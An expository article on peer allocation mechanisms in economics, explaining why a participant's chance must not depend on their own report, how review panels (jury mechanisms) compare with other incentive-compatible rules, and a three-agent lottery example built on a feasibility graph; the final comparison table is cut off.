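# Dominant-strategy mechanisms for allocating a scarce good among agents who evaluate one another

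## The allocation problem and the condition that removes the gain from lying

Peer allocation is the problem of giving a scarce good to one of several people who want it when those same people know who should have it. Researchers can usually judge each other's proposals better than a funding agency's staff can, and villagers know which of their neighbours had a bad harvest. The oil company BP reportedly had its business units review one another's requests for capital. Economists study such cases within mechanism design, which looks for rules that work even though people hold private information and may misreport it. Peer allocation is unusual within that field because the participants hold information about one another and are both voters and candidates, as Olckers and Walsh (2022) note in their survey *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*. In an auction, by contrast, bidders hold information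 about themselves, and an election separates voters from candidates.

Niemeyer and Preusser (2025) give the most general treatment in *Optimal Allocation with Peer Information*. They look for the rule that serves the owner of the good best when no one can profit from a false report and no money changes hands. A later version (Niemeyer and Preusser, 2026) is forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*.

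### Three applicants who score one another

Ada, Ben and Cai apply for one research grant. Each scores the other two from 0 to 10, nobody scores themselves, and the highest average wins. Their honest scores are these:

| | Ada | Ben | Cai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from Ada | – | 9 | 6 |
| Score from Ben | 8 | – | 6 |
| Score from Cai | 8 | 8 | – |
| Average | 8.0 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

Ben wins, but if Ada gives him a 6 instead of a 9, his average falls to 7.0 and she wins with her unchanged 8.0. Ben can reason the same way. If each expects a low score from the other and they give each other 2s, both averages drop to 5.0 and the grant goes to Cai, whom both had rated lowest.

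Banning self-scores did not help, and neither would switching from scores to nominations. In an example from Olckers and Walsh, a participant who would otherwise tie with a rival for most nominations can win outright by leaving the rival off his list. People do take such opportunities, both in promotion contests at work and in laboratory games. The survey sorts the remedies into audits that catch and punish manipulation, rewards for truthful reports, and rules under which a participant's report does not affect his own chance of winning. Most of the theory concerns rules of the last kind, as does everything that follows.

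### The model

The principal owns the good, and the agents are the two or more people or bodies that want it. In Niemeyer and Preusser's model, an agent gets a payoff of 1 from the good and 0 without it, and does not care which of the others wins. Giving the good to agent i is worth uᵢ to the principal, a number between −1 and 1, and keeping it is worth 0. A negative uᵢ means that the principal would rather keep the good than give it to agent i.

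Nobody observes these values at the start. Each agent's type is everything it privately knows about itself and the others. For example, Ada's type might be "my project is shaky, Ben's is excellent, I have no view on Cai's". Each agent has a finite number of possible types, and at least two. A type profile, written θ, lists one type for each agent. Types and values follow a joint probability distribution μ, which allows any dependence among them. Ada's type may be evidence about Ben's value or Ben's type, or it may be uninformative.

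This freedom is the main difference from earlier work on allocation without payments, most of which assumes that types are statistically independent. Under independence, an agent's own type is the only source of information about that agent's worth, so peers have nothing useful to report. The agents also need not agree with μ, which can be the principal's own belief about who knows what.

A mechanism turns the reported types into chances. It is a function q under which agent i wins with probability qᵢ(θ) when the reports are θ. There is only one good, so at every type profile the chances must satisfy

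Σᵢ qᵢ(θ) ≤ 1.

If the probabilities qᵢ add up to less than 1, the principal keeps the good with the remaining probability. One can also read qᵢ as agent i's share of a divisible budget, provided the principal's benefit rises in proportion to the share.

The model has no payments. In an auction, bidders have a reason not to overstate the value of the object, because they may have to pay for it. Economists also know how to use payments to extract information that several people share, though these schemes depend on precise knowledge of what each participant believes about the others. Neither approach carries over to grants, since charging the winner £5,000 for a £50,000 grant would only reduce the grant to £45,000. In other settings, payments are possible but unattractive. If a village auctioned its food aid, for example, the food would go to the households with cash.

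### Why an agent's report cannot move its own chance

A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive-compatible, or DIC, if each agent does at least as well by reporting its true type as by reporting any other, whatever the other agents report. Write θ₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone except i. Since an agent cares only about its own chance, the condition for an agent of type θᵢ who considers posing as type θ′ᵢ is

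qᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ≥ qᵢ(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ).

This has to hold for every pair of types, so it must also hold with the two swapped. An agent whose true type is θ′ᵢ must not gain by posing as θᵢ:

qᵢ(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ≥ qᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ).

Both inequalities hold only if the two chances are equal. The types were arbitrary, so agent i's chance is the same for every report i could make. Conversely, if an agent's report never affects its own chance, lying gains it nothing, so the mechanism is DIC.

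The result does not depend on how badly anyone wants the good. An earlier version of the argument, in Niemeyer and Preusser's *Simple Allocation with Correlated Types* (2023), lets the payoff from winning vary with everybody's information. That payoff multiplies both sides of each inequality and cancels. If the good is a chore that nobody wants, the payoff is negative and both inequalities reverse, but the conclusion still holds. The proof requires only that an agent never switches between wanting the good and not wanting it.

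The condition is so severe because the mechanism has no payments. In an auction, a bidder with a high valuation will pay a high price for a high chance of winning, while one with a low valuation prefers to pay little and probably lose. The seller can offer both deals and let each bidder choose. Without payments, every type of every agent wants the highest chance on offer. If two reports led to different chances, all types would make the one with the higher chance.

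The highest-average rule fails the test, because Ada's chance is 0 when she gives Ben a 9 and 1 when she gives him a 6. Computer scientists and economists who work on nominations and on dividing money call the same condition impartiality. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) defines it for scores: if two sets of scores differ only in those cast by agent i, then i must have the same chance of selection under both. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) states that the two ideas are equivalent when an agent's payoff depends only on its own selection.

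The condition removes the gain from lying but does not reward accuracy, so it gives an agent no reason to prefer a careful report to a careless one. *Optimal Impartial Selection* mentions that the condition could in principle be combined with separate rewards for accuracy.

A principal could also adopt the weaker standard of Bayesian incentive compatibility, which requires only that telling the truth be best on average, given an agent's beliefs about the others. The principal can then cross-check reports against each other, as Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues (2023) do in *Mechanisms without transfers for fully biased agents*, and agents' reports about themselves can become somewhat useful again. In *Selecting a winner with external referees*, for example, the planner draws up a shortlist from outside referees' reports and then uses the candidates' own reports to break ties. But the rule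 works only if the principal has the agents' beliefs roughly right. Dominant-strategy mechanisms avoid that dependence, and in this setting, as Makihara (2026) remarks in *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities*, robustness to beliefs requires nothing extra.

The assumption that agents do not care who else wins matters more, and it is often false. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) studies agents who most want the good for themselves, then for a friend, and least for an enemy. Own-report independence is still necessary but no longer sufficient, because an agent must also be unable to steer the good towards friends or away from enemies. If the planner does not know who is friends with whom, no DIC mechanism always picks a needy agent when there is one. If the planner knows which pairs are neutral towards each other, a rule that uses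 only neutral parties' reports works, as long as every two agents have a neutral acquaintance in common.

Goodwill among agents can help or hurt the principal. In Makihara's model, every agent benefits somewhat when the good goes to a more productive recipient, so a weak candidate may prefer to lose to a strong one. Different types can therefore have different preferences, and the swapping proof no longer works. The principal can give the good to the best agent, whatever the agents believe about each other, if and only if at least two of them know everyone's valuation.

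### Peer value

Return to agents who care only about themselves. The principal wants the highest expected benefit:

U(q) = Σ_θ μ(θ) Σᵢ qᵢ(θ) E[uᵢ | θ],

where E[uᵢ | θ] is the expected benefit of giving the good to i, judged from everybody's types, i's own included. In a DIC mechanism qᵢ(θ) does not vary with i's type, so we can write it qᵢ(θ₋ᵢ). The same chance then multiplies E[uᵢ | θ] for each of i's possible types, and we can average over those types first. The average is E[uᵢ | θ₋ᵢ], the expected benefit of giving the good to i judged only from what the others report. This is agent i's peer value, vᵢ(θ₋ᵢ), and the objective becomes

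U(q) = Σ_θ μ(θ) Σᵢ qᵢ(θ₋ᵢ) vᵢ(θ₋ᵢ).

An agent's report about its own type cannot affect whether it receives the good, even if the agent is honest and knows more about its project than anyone else.

This can lower the expected value of the project the principal funds. Suppose Ada's project is worth 1 or 0, and only she knows which. Based on her colleagues' reports, the probability that it is worth 1 is 70 per cent. The next best use of the money is Cai's project, which has a peer value of 0.5 regardless of what Ada knows. The best the principal can do is fund Ada, for an expected value of 0.7. A principal who knew what Ada knows would fund her when her project is good and Cai when it is not, for an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

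Ada's information about herself may still be relevant to another agent's case. If she and Cai farm adjoining fields, her report that her harvest failed is evidence that his failed too, and the principal can use it to raise Cai's peer value.

Leaving out self-assessments can also distort rankings based on simple averages, a point Olckers and Walsh credit to work by Ng and Sun. Suppose Ada gives herself 10 and Ben 9, while Ben, a harsher marker, gives himself 5 and Ada 6. Both put Ada first, and with all scores counted she leads by 8 to 7. Without the self-scores, Ben leads by 9 to 6, only because Ada marks more generously. Peer value avoids this defect in theory because it is an expectation, not an average of marks, so a principal who knows that Ada is generous discounts her 9. But this requires the principal to know a lot about how the agents mark.

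### Commitments, and what they rule out

Under own-report independence, agent i's report cannot change i's chance of getting the good. So if the principal gives i the good at one type profile, i must also get it at every profile that differs only in i's type. Niemeyer and Preusser call this a commitment. It consists of an agent i and a list of the other agents' types, and it means that i gets the good whenever the others report that list, whatever i reports.

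Take three agents, of whom agents 1 and 2 have two possible types each and agent 3 has three. The twelve type profiles form a box two points wide, two high and three deep, with agent 1's type varying across the width, agent 2's along the height and agent 3's along the depth. Each commitment is a straight line of points in one of these directions. There are six lines for agent 1, six for agent 2 and four for agent 3. If the principal makes two commitments whose lines belong to different agents and meet at a point, she has promised the same good twice and cannot honour both. A promise to agent 3 covers three points and rules out six other promises, three to agent 1 and three to agent 2.

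Now look along one of agent 3's lines, where the reports of agents 1 and 2 stay fixed. Let agent 3's three types be equally likely, with these peer values:

| Agent 3's report | Peer value of agent 1 | Peer value of agent 2 | Peer value of agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Second type | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Third type | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The last column is constant by definition. If the principal promises the good to agent 3, the line yields 0.7, and the principal makes no use of what agent 3 knows about the other two. If the principal instead rules agent 3 out and follows its advice, the line yields (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.8. Ruling agent 3 out is therefore better here, but promising it the good would be better if its peer value were 0.85.

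The principal can also mix the two options by giving agent 3 the good with probability one half whatever it reports, and otherwise letting its report decide who gets the good. On this line that yields 0.75, halfway between the two pure options. So the principal can give an agent the good, use its information, or do each in part, but it cannot fully do both.

Giving agent 1 the good at the first point, as agent 3 advises, also commits the mechanism to giving agent 1 the good at a profile off the line, where agent 1's type is different and some other award might have been better. Every choice constrains choices elsewhere in the box. Review panels avoid these conflicts by deciding in advance who may judge and who may win, with no one doing both, but they risk putting the best candidate on the panel, where that person cannot win.

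### Why the best rule sits at a corner

The set of DIC mechanisms is convex. Any weighted average of two DIC mechanisms is also DIC, because each agent's chance of receiving the good remains independent of its own report and the chances still add up to at most 1. The objective is linear, so the value of a weighted average of two mechanisms is the same weighted average of their values.

A square is enough to see what follows. Let the principal consult only agent 2 about agent 1, and let agent 2 be equally likely to praise or to disparage. Agent 1's peer value is 0.6 after praise and −0.4 after disparagement. Agent 2 never wins. A mechanism is then a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, agent 1's chance a after praise and its chance b after disparagement, and all such pairs fill a square. The principal's benefit is

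½ × 0.6 × a − ½ × 0.4 × b = 0.3a − 0.2b.

At the four corners this comes to 0 for never giving agent 1 the good, 0.1 for always giving it, 0.3 for giving it only after praise, and −0.2 for giving it only after disparagement. The centre of the square, a coin toss regardless of the report, yields 0.05, the average of the corners. No point inside the square can beat the best corner, because the value at any such point is a weighted average of the corner values. If there is a tie, a whole side of the square is equally good, including its corners.

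Economists call such a corner an extreme point, meaning a DIC mechanism that is not a weighted average of other DIC mechanisms. With more agents and types, the set of DIC mechanisms has more dimensions than the square, but it still has finitely many corners. Every DIC mechanism is a weighted average of corners, and at least one corner is optimal.

A deterministic mechanism gives each agent the good with probability 0 or 1. If the principal draws one of several deterministic DIC mechanisms at random and applies it, the expected benefit is a weighted average of their individual expected benefits, so always using the best of them does at least as well. Randomizing can therefore improve on deterministic mechanisms only through corners that are themselves lotteries. Such corners exist once there are three agents and one of them has at least three types.

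Every deterministic DIC mechanism is an extreme point of the set of DIC mechanisms, because its allocation probabilities are all 0 or 1, and neither number is an average of other numbers between 0 and 1. Niemeyer and Preusser show that every extreme point is the unique optimal mechanism for some distribution of types and values, so the principal cannot rule out any of them without knowing the distribution.

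## Review panels whose members cannot win

In a 2023 working paper, Niemeyer and Preusser call a review panel of this kind a jury mechanism. Its jurors never win, and the principal ignores its candidates' reports. The paper defines a jury mechanism by one condition, that any agent whose report can change the outcome has no chance of winning.

Every jury mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DIC) because no agent's report affects her own chance of winning the good. A juror's chance is 0 whatever she reports, and a candidate's report does not affect the allocation. This holds however the principal uses the jurors' reports.

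The best use is easy to describe. Let J be the set of jurors and θ_J their reports. The principal works out each candidate's expected benefit given θ_J and picks the highest, or keeps the good if every candidate's figure is negative. Her expected benefit is

E[ max( 0, max over candidates k of E[uₖ | θ_J] ) ],

without the 0 if she has to award the good to somebody. In practice the jurors could meet, pool what they know and choose. That works if each juror, having no chance of winning, wants the same winner as the principal. Jurors who favour friends, look down on minorities or simply have another idea of merit are a different matter, and Niemeyer and Preusser point out that the principal then needs a voting rule for the jury as well.

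### Why very small groups can do no better

Theorem 1 in the 2025 version of Niemeyer and Preusser's paper shows that every DIC mechanism is a randomisation over jury mechanisms when there are two agents, or when there are up to three agents and allocation is mandatory, meaning the good must always go to some agent. In these cases, the principal can therefore do no better than use the best jury mechanism without randomising.

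The case of two agents shows the whole argument. Suppose that under some deterministic DIC mechanism Ada wins when Ben reports b, and Ben wins when Ada reports a. If the reports are a and b, both of them win, which is impossible. So at most one of them can ever win, and the other can only be a juror.

Chances can also lie between 0 and 1. In that case, we can raise each of Ada's fractional chances by a tiny amount and lower each of Ben's by the same amount. Where both chances are fractional, the total does not change. Where only Ada's is fractional, Ben's must be 0, so the total is below 1 and there is room for the increase. The opposite change is also feasible, and the original mechanism is the average of the two results. A mechanism with a fractional chance is therefore never an extreme point. The extreme points are all deterministic, so they are all juries, and every DIC mechanism is a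 weighted average of them.

The three-agent case takes more work. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, prove that if a deterministic impartial mechanism must always allocate the prize, either the same agent always wins or one agent chooses between the other two. They credit the result essentially to Kato and Ohseto, who had stated it for exchange economies.

The proof starts from a rule that is not constant, so some agent, say Ada, can change the winner at some pair of reports by Ben and Cai. She cannot make herself win or lose, so she must be moving the good between the other two. Suppose that, at this pair, Ben wins when she reports s and Cai wins when she reports t. If Ada reports s and Cai changes his report, Cai still loses, because his own report cannot help him. Ada cannot win either, since she would then also win after switching to t, where Cai wins whatever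 he reports. Somebody has to win, so Ben does. Ben's own report cannot make him lose, so he wins whenever Ada reports s, whatever he and Cai report. By the same reasoning Cai wins whenever she reports t, so Ada alone decides who wins and never wins herself.

Lotteries remain. Consider a mechanism that tosses a coin to choose the juror. On heads, Ada picks Ben or Cai. On tails, Ben picks Ada or Cai. The chances are:

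| | Ben backs Ada | Ben backs Cai |
|---|---|---|
| Ada backs Ben | Ada ½, Ben ½ | Ben ½, Cai ½ |
| Ada backs Cai | Ada ½, Cai ½ | Cai 1 |

Ada's chance depends only on Ben's report, so it must be the same all the way down a column. Ben's must be the same along a row. Cai's may differ from cell to cell, because it depends on both reports. If we raise Ada's chance in the left column to 0.6 and lower Ben's in the top row to 0.4, the top left cell still adds up to 1. For the other cells to add up to 1, Cai's chance must rise by 0.1 in the top right and fall by 0.1 in the bottom left. The result is the same pair of panels with a biased coin. Continuing until Ada's chance reaches 1 makes Ben the only juror, and shifting the other way until Ben's chance reaches 1 makes Ada the only juror.

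Niemeyer and Preusser show that such a shift is always available with three agents under mandatory allocation. Given any DIC mechanism with a fractional chance, they mark some of the chances red and others blue, so that each type profile has either no marks or exactly one red and one blue. Raising the red chances and lowering the blue ones, or the reverse, yields two other DIC mechanisms with the original halfway between them. The marking is difficult because it must be consistent across all type profiles, and a change in one agent's type may change the partner with whom Ada shares a lottery from Ben to Cai. With a fourth agent, consistent marking is sometimes impossible. The same problem arises with three agents when the principal may keep the good, because keeping it works like giving it to a fourth agent with nothing to report.

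### What a panel gives up

Suppose each of the three projects is independently good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0) with equal probability, and each researcher knows the quality of the other two projects. If Ada is the juror, she picks a good project unless Ben's and Cai's are both bad, so the winner is good with probability 3/4. A principal who knew everything the three researchers know would pick a good project unless all three were bad, so the winner would be good with probability 7/8. The difference of 1/8 is the probability that only Ada's project is good. By Theorem 1, no DIC mechanism can do better than 3/4 here if the principal has to make an award.

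If she may keep the money, she can reach 7/8 with these rules:

- Ada wins if Ben and Cai both call her project good.
- Ben wins if Cai calls Ada's project bad and Ada calls Ben's good.
- Cai wins if Ben calls Ada's project bad, and Ada calls Ben's bad and Cai's good.

No one's own report appears in the condition for their own award, so the mechanism is DIC. It also never awards the good to two agents, because any two awards require opposite reports from the third agent. Ada's and Ben's awards require opposite reports about Ada from Cai, Ada's and Cai's require opposite reports about Ada from Ben, and Ben's and Cai's require opposite reports about Ben from Ada. When everyone is honest, the good goes to the first agent with a good project, in the order Ada, Ben, Cai.

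The drawback is that some contradictory reports leave the good with the principal. Suppose Cai calls Ada's project good, Ben calls it bad, and Ada calls both men's projects good. Nobody wins, because an award to any of the three would conflict with the outcome under another set of reports. If Ada won, she would still have to win after changing her report to call Ben's project bad, but Cai wins in that case. If Ben won, he would still have to win after calling Ada's project good, but then Ada wins. If Cai won, he would still have to win after calling Ada's project bad, but then Ben wins. Honest agents who observe the projects perfectly never send such reports, but the mechanism must still specify an outcome for them, and that requirement is enough to lower the best achievable chance from 7/8 to 3/4.

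The loss from using a panel shrinks quickly as the group grows. With ten researchers and one juror, there is a 511/512 chance that the winner's project is good, since it is bad only if all nine candidates have bad projects. Using everyone's information would raise the chance to 1023/1024, because the juror's own project matters only if the other nine are all bad.

One juror is enough in this example because each researcher sees perfectly. A second juror would only take a candidate out of the pool and lower the chance to 255/256. Jurors who make mistakes are another matter. Let each juror's view of each candidate be right four times in five, with independent errors, and let the principal fund the candidate with the most favourable reports. With ten researchers the figures are:

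| Jurors | Candidates | Chance that the winner is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.799 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.957 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.964 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.955 |

Four is the best number. A fifth juror makes the judgement more reliable, but this no longer makes up for the lost candidate.

Niemeyer and Preusser leave open the harder question of who should sit on the jury. In their example, a group is choosing a president, and a popular member may be both the best person for the post and, because she knows everyone, the best judge of the others. This conflict eases somewhat if the group makes such awards regularly, because the principal can promise today's jurors a place among the candidates later or expect past winners to serve on the jury.

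### Large groups of interchangeable agents

Niemeyer and Preusser give an example in which adding one person makes a panel at least as good as any DIC mechanism for the original group. Everyone in a field knows the same public facts about each project. Each researcher also has private information about her own project that is no evidence about anyone else's. A newcomer who knows the public facts joins and becomes the only juror. The principal loses the researchers' private information, but a DIC mechanism could not have used it to decide their own awards.

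Theorem 7 in the 2025 version generalises this. The gap between the best jury and the best DIC mechanism vanishes as the group grows if the agents are exchangeable either as sources of information or as recipients. The working paper defines agents as exchangeable sources if, given agent i's worth, shuffling the other agents' types does not change their joint distribution. Any two colleagues are then equally well placed to judge a third, though the third may still know far more about herself than they do.

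To prove it, Niemeyer and Preusser take any DIC mechanism for n agents, add n newcomers, and pair each original agent with one of them. The newcomers become the jury and the original agents become the candidates. The principal feeds the newcomers' reports into the old mechanism as though the original agents had sent them, and awards the good accordingly. The candidates' chances of winning still add up to at most 1, and no juror can win.

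Ada's chance of winning in the old mechanism depended on the reports of the other n − 1 original agents and not on her own. It now depends in the same way on the reports of n − 1 newcomers, which are as informative about her as the old ones were. Her expected contribution to the principal's benefit is therefore unchanged, as is every other original agent's, and the principal loses nothing. This step needs the DIC condition, because if Ada's chance had depended on her own report, no newcomer could have replaced what she knows about herself.

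Write Vₙ for the value of the best DIC mechanism with n agents and Jₙ for that of the best jury. A jury mechanism is DIC, so Jₙ cannot exceed Vₙ, and the doubling argument adds the other bound:

Jₙ ≤ Vₙ ≤ J₂ₙ.

Jₙ never falls as agents join, because the principal can ignore the new ones, and it cannot exceed 1. It therefore converges, J₂ₙ converges to the same limit, and so does Vₙ, which lies between them. The inequality also implies that, for any number of agents, the loss from using a jury is at most what a jury would gain from doubling the pool.

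If agents are exchangeable as recipients, the roles reverse, with the original agents on the jury and the newcomers as candidates. This condition holds, for instance, if an award would be worth the same whoever received it and the agents differ only in what they know about whether it is worth making. Whenever the old mechanism would have given the good to Ada, the newcomer paired with her gets it. Ada's own report played no part in her award, so the reports that led to it are as favourable to the newcomer as they were to her.

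A large jury does not necessarily find the best candidate. In the example of the single newcomer, the panel uses only the public facts, which may be a poor guide to who is best. The panel matches the best DIC mechanism because that mechanism has no more information to use. Exchangeability is also a strong assumption where knowledge is local. If every farmer knows only the two farms next to his, someone from the far side of the village cannot stand in for a neighbour. Niemeyer and Preusser construct an environment in which the best jury's value stays at 2/3 however many agents join.

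### Why the agents cannot all have the same say

Dividing a group into judges and candidates looks unfair, and a principal might prefer to count everyone's report alike. This would keep the judges' identities private, give everyone the same voting rights and simplify the rule. A mechanism is anonymous if no agent's chance of getting the good changes when two other agents swap reports. Niemeyer and Preusser's working paper shows that if all agents have the same possible reports, every anonymous DIC mechanism with mandatory allocation ignores all reports (Theorem 6.2).

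For deterministic mechanisms the proof is short. Suppose Ada's report can determine whether Ben wins. With Ben reporting r and everyone else's report fixed, he loses when she reports s and wins when she reports t. Ada cannot be the winner when she reports s, because her own report does not affect whether she wins, and she would then win with t as well. So a third agent wins when Ada reports s and loses the good when she switches to t. Now let Ada and Ben trade places, so that Ada reports r and Ben switches from s to t. By anonymity the other agents fare exactly as before, so Ben's switch also takes the good away from the third agent. It cannot go to Ben, since his own report does not affect whether he wins, so it goes to Ada.

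Finally, suppose both report t. Ben wins, because he won when Ada reported t and his own report does not affect whether he wins. Ada likewise wins, because she won when Ben reported t. But there is only one good, so they cannot both win, and Ada could not have had that influence.

Drawing the juror by lot does not avoid this problem. By Theorem 1, every DIC mechanism for three agents under mandatory allocation is a lottery over fixed winners and panels of one, so the effect of one agent's report does not depend on what the others report. Let a be the change in Ada's chance of winning when another agent reports x instead of y. By anonymity, a is the same whether that agent is Ben or Cai. Define b for Ben and c for Cai in the same way. The three chances always add up to 1, and no agent's report affects their own chance. If Cai switches from y to x, Ada's chance changes by a and Ben's by b,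 so a + b = 0. Similarly, a switch by Ben gives a + c = 0, and one by Ada gives b + c = 0. The only solution is a = b = c = 0, so no report affects anyone's chance. For larger groups, Niemeyer and Preusser use a longer argument that adds up such effects over all pairs of agents.

The result implies that the principal gains nothing from the agents' reports when permuting the agents leaves the joint distribution of types and values unchanged. She can then average any mechanism over all permutations without losing anything, and the averaged mechanism ignores all reports because it treats everybody alike. If she has to make an award, she may as well draw the winner by lot.

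The theorem does not apply when each ballot names a colleague, because nobody can name himself and the agents therefore have different sets of possible reports. Drawing one ballot at random and following it is then a DIC rule. Another option is to weaken anonymity. Under Niemeyer and Preusser's partial anonymity, swapping two agents' reports must leave a third agent's chance of winning unchanged only if both of them have some influence on it, so some agents may have no say at all. The deterministic DIC mechanisms that satisfy partial anonymity are exactly the deterministic juries in which the principal counts all jurors' reports alike (Theorem 6.5).

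The working paper shows that if two agents both influence a third, they influence exactly the same people. So the influential agents fall into blocks, each with its own set of possible winners. If there were two blocks, some combination of reports from one would make Ben win, and some combination from the other would make Cai win. Both combinations could arise at once, and the good would then have two winners. So there is at most one block, the jury. Its members all influence the same people and cannot influence themselves, so they cannot influence each other either. Jurors can therefore be equal to one another, but not to the candidates.

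A principal who may keep the good has more freedom. Suppose Ada and Ben each approve or disapprove of the other, and each wins with probability one half if the other approves and zero otherwise. This rule treats them identically, is DIC, and uses both reports. If both approve, their probabilities add up to 1. If only Ada approves, Ben wins half the time and the principal keeps the good the other half. The proof of Theorem 6.2 no longer applies, because Ben's extra chance comes from the principal's share rather than another agent's.

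This is still a lottery over juries, as Theorem 1 requires with two agents. Ada judges Ben if the coin lands heads, and Ben judges Ada if it lands tails. With three agents, withholding the good allows mechanisms that are not lotteries over juries. Niemeyer and Preusser construct an anonymous mechanism for three agents with seven types each that no lottery over deterministic DIC mechanisms can reproduce.

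Equal treatment may or may not lower the principal's payoff. Suppose an award to a good agent is worth 1 and an award to a bad one −1, Ada and Ben are each independently good with probability one half, and each knows the other's quality. Letting Ada judge Ben, letting Ben judge Ada, and the symmetric rule all yield 0.5, while a principal who knew both qualities would get 0.75. But if Ben could not tell good from bad, letting him judge would yield 0, and the symmetric rule would yield only 0.25, half of what the principal gets by letting Ada judge.

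## A three-agent lottery that no mixture of fixed rules can reproduce

With two agents, every DIC mechanism is a lottery over review panels, so the principal can draw a panel at random and announce it before asking for reports. This is no longer true when there are three agents, one of them has three possible types, and the principal may keep the good. The best mechanism may then need a coin toss after the reports, and no random draw among fixed rules can replace it. Niemeyer and Preusser show when this happens by representing the allocation problem as a network, which they call the feasibility graph.

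### Promises that conflict

Each vertex of the feasibility graph represents a commitment to give a particular agent the good whenever the others report a particular list of types. An edge connects two commitments if they are to different agents and some type profile triggers both.

Suppose Ada has three possible types and Ben has two. The graph then has five points, two for promises to Ada and three for promises to Ben. Every promise to Ada conflicts with every promise to Ben, so when there are only two agents, one of them can only be a juror.

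With a third agent, many pairs of promises to different agents have no line between them, so the principal can keep both. For the box of twelve type profiles in which agents 1 and 2 have two types each and agent 3 has three, the graph has sixteen points and 36 lines.

A deterministic DIC mechanism is a set of promises, each giving the good to one agent if the others make particular reports. Draw each possible promise as a point, and join two promises with a line if they would give the good to different agents at the same type profile. The mechanism's promises then form a stable set, which is a set of points with no line between any two of them. Conversely, every stable set yields a DIC mechanism, because a promise to an agent depends only on what the others report. At each type profile, the principal gives the good to the agent whose promise applies, or keeps it if none does.

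A stochastic mechanism gives each promise a chance between 0 and 1. At every type profile, exactly one promise per agent applies, and the chances of these promises must add up to at most 1. Checking the promises two at a time is not enough, because three promises with a chance of ½ each would pass every such check, yet their chances would add up to 1½ if all three applied at the same profile.

The graph contains the information needed for the right check, because promises that all conflict with one another can always come due at a single type profile. A promise to Ada specifies types for Ben and Cai, one to Ben specifies types for Ada and Cai, and one to Cai specifies types for Ada and Ben. If each pair of these promises can come due together, the promises agree wherever they specify a type for the same person, so all three describe one profile. A fractional stable set assigns a chance to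 each point so that the chances in any group of points all joined to one another add up to at most 1.

Niemeyer and Preusser state in Lemma 1 that deterministic DIC mechanisms correspond one to one to the stable sets of the feasibility graph, and DIC mechanisms in general to its fractional stable sets.

We can also compute the principal's benefit from the graph. The weight of each promise is the probability that the other agents have the specified types, multiplied by the agent's peer value when they do. The benefit of a mechanism is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the chance that the mechanism gives to the promise.

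### An example with five possible type profiles

In their 2023 working paper, Niemeyer and Preusser construct a case where the best mechanism is a lottery of the new kind. Ada's type is l or r (left or right), Ben's is u or d (up or down), and Cai's is f, c or b (front, centre or back). The letters stand for positions in the box. The profile ldc means that Ada is l, Ben is d and Cai is c.

Only five of the twelve profiles can occur, each with probability 1/5. An award to Ada is worth 5 if she is l, and an award to Ben is worth 5 if he is d. An award to Cai is worth 5(1 − ρ) if he is f or b, where ρ is a discount between 0 and ½. All other awards are worth 0. (The model caps values at 1, but dividing everything by five changes only the units.)

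| Type profile | Worth of Ada | Worth of Ben | Worth of Cai | The lottery tosses a coin between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ldc | 5 | 5 | 0 | Ada and Ben |
| rdb | 0 | 5 | 5(1 − ρ) | Ben and Cai |
| rub | 0 | 0 | 5(1 − ρ) | Ben and Cai |
| ruf | 0 | 0 | 5(1 − ρ) | Ada and Cai |
| luf | 5 | 0 | 5(1 − ρ) | Ada and Cai |

Each agent observes only their own worth, but so few profiles can occur that each agent's type is evidence about the others' types. If Cai is c, the profile must be ldc. If he is b, Ada must be r, and if he is f, Ben must be u. This makes Cai a useful juror. He is also the safest recipient, because an award to him is worth something at four of the five profiles. The principal would therefore like to use him as both juror and recipient.

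Seven of the sixteen promises have positive weight. In the order below, each promise conflicts with the next, and promise 7 conflicts with promise 1.

| Promise | The good goes to | if the others report | Weight | Conflicts with the next promise at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | Ben d, Cai c | 1 | rdc |
| 2 | Cai | Ada r, Ben d | 1 − ρ | rdb |
| 3 | Ben | Ada r, Cai b | 1 | rub |
| 4 | Cai | Ada r, Ben u | 2(1 − ρ) | ruf |
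| 5 | Ada | Ben u, Cai f | 1 | luf |
| 6 | Cai | Ada l, Ben u | 1 − ρ | luc |
| 7 | Ben | Ada l, Cai c | 1 | ldc |

Promise 1, for example, applies at ldc and rdc. Only ldc can occur, and an award to Ada is worth 5 there, so the promise's weight is 1/5 × 5 = 1. Promise 4 is worth 5(1 − ρ) at both rub and ruf, so its weight is 2(1 − ρ).

Promises that are not neighbours in this order never conflict. For example, promise 1 requires Ben to report d and promise 4 requires him to report u, so they cannot fall due together. The seven promises therefore form an odd hole, a closed loop of an odd number of points, at least five, in which lines connect only neighbours.

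The lottery gives each of the seven promises a chance of ½ and the other nine a chance of 0. Wherever two neighbours meet, their chances add up to exactly 1. Its benefit is half the sum of the weights:

½ × [1 + (1 − ρ) + 1 + 2(1 − ρ) + 1 + (1 − ρ) + 1] = 4 − 2ρ.

The lottery must also cover profiles that honest reports never produce. The principal keeps the good for certain at two of these, ldf and ldb, and with probability ½ at rdf, ruc and lub.

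A deterministic mechanism can keep only one of any two neighbouring promises, so it can keep at most three of the seven. There are seven ways to keep three. Keeping promises 1, 4 and 6, or 2, 4 and 7, yields 4 − 3ρ. Keeping 1, 3 and 5, or 3, 5 and 7, yields 3. The other three ways yield 4 − 4ρ or 3 − ρ, which never exceed max{4 − 3ρ, 3}. This maximum is therefore the best a deterministic DIC mechanism can achieve.

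The principal can obtain all of these best deterministic results with a single juror. To keep promises 1, 4 and 6, she lets Ben decide between Cai, if he reports u, and Ada, if he reports d. To keep 2, 4 and 7, she makes Ada the juror, and to keep 1, 3 and 5 or 3, 5 and 7, she makes Cai the juror. The benefits compare as follows:

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = ¼ | ρ = ⅓ | ρ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
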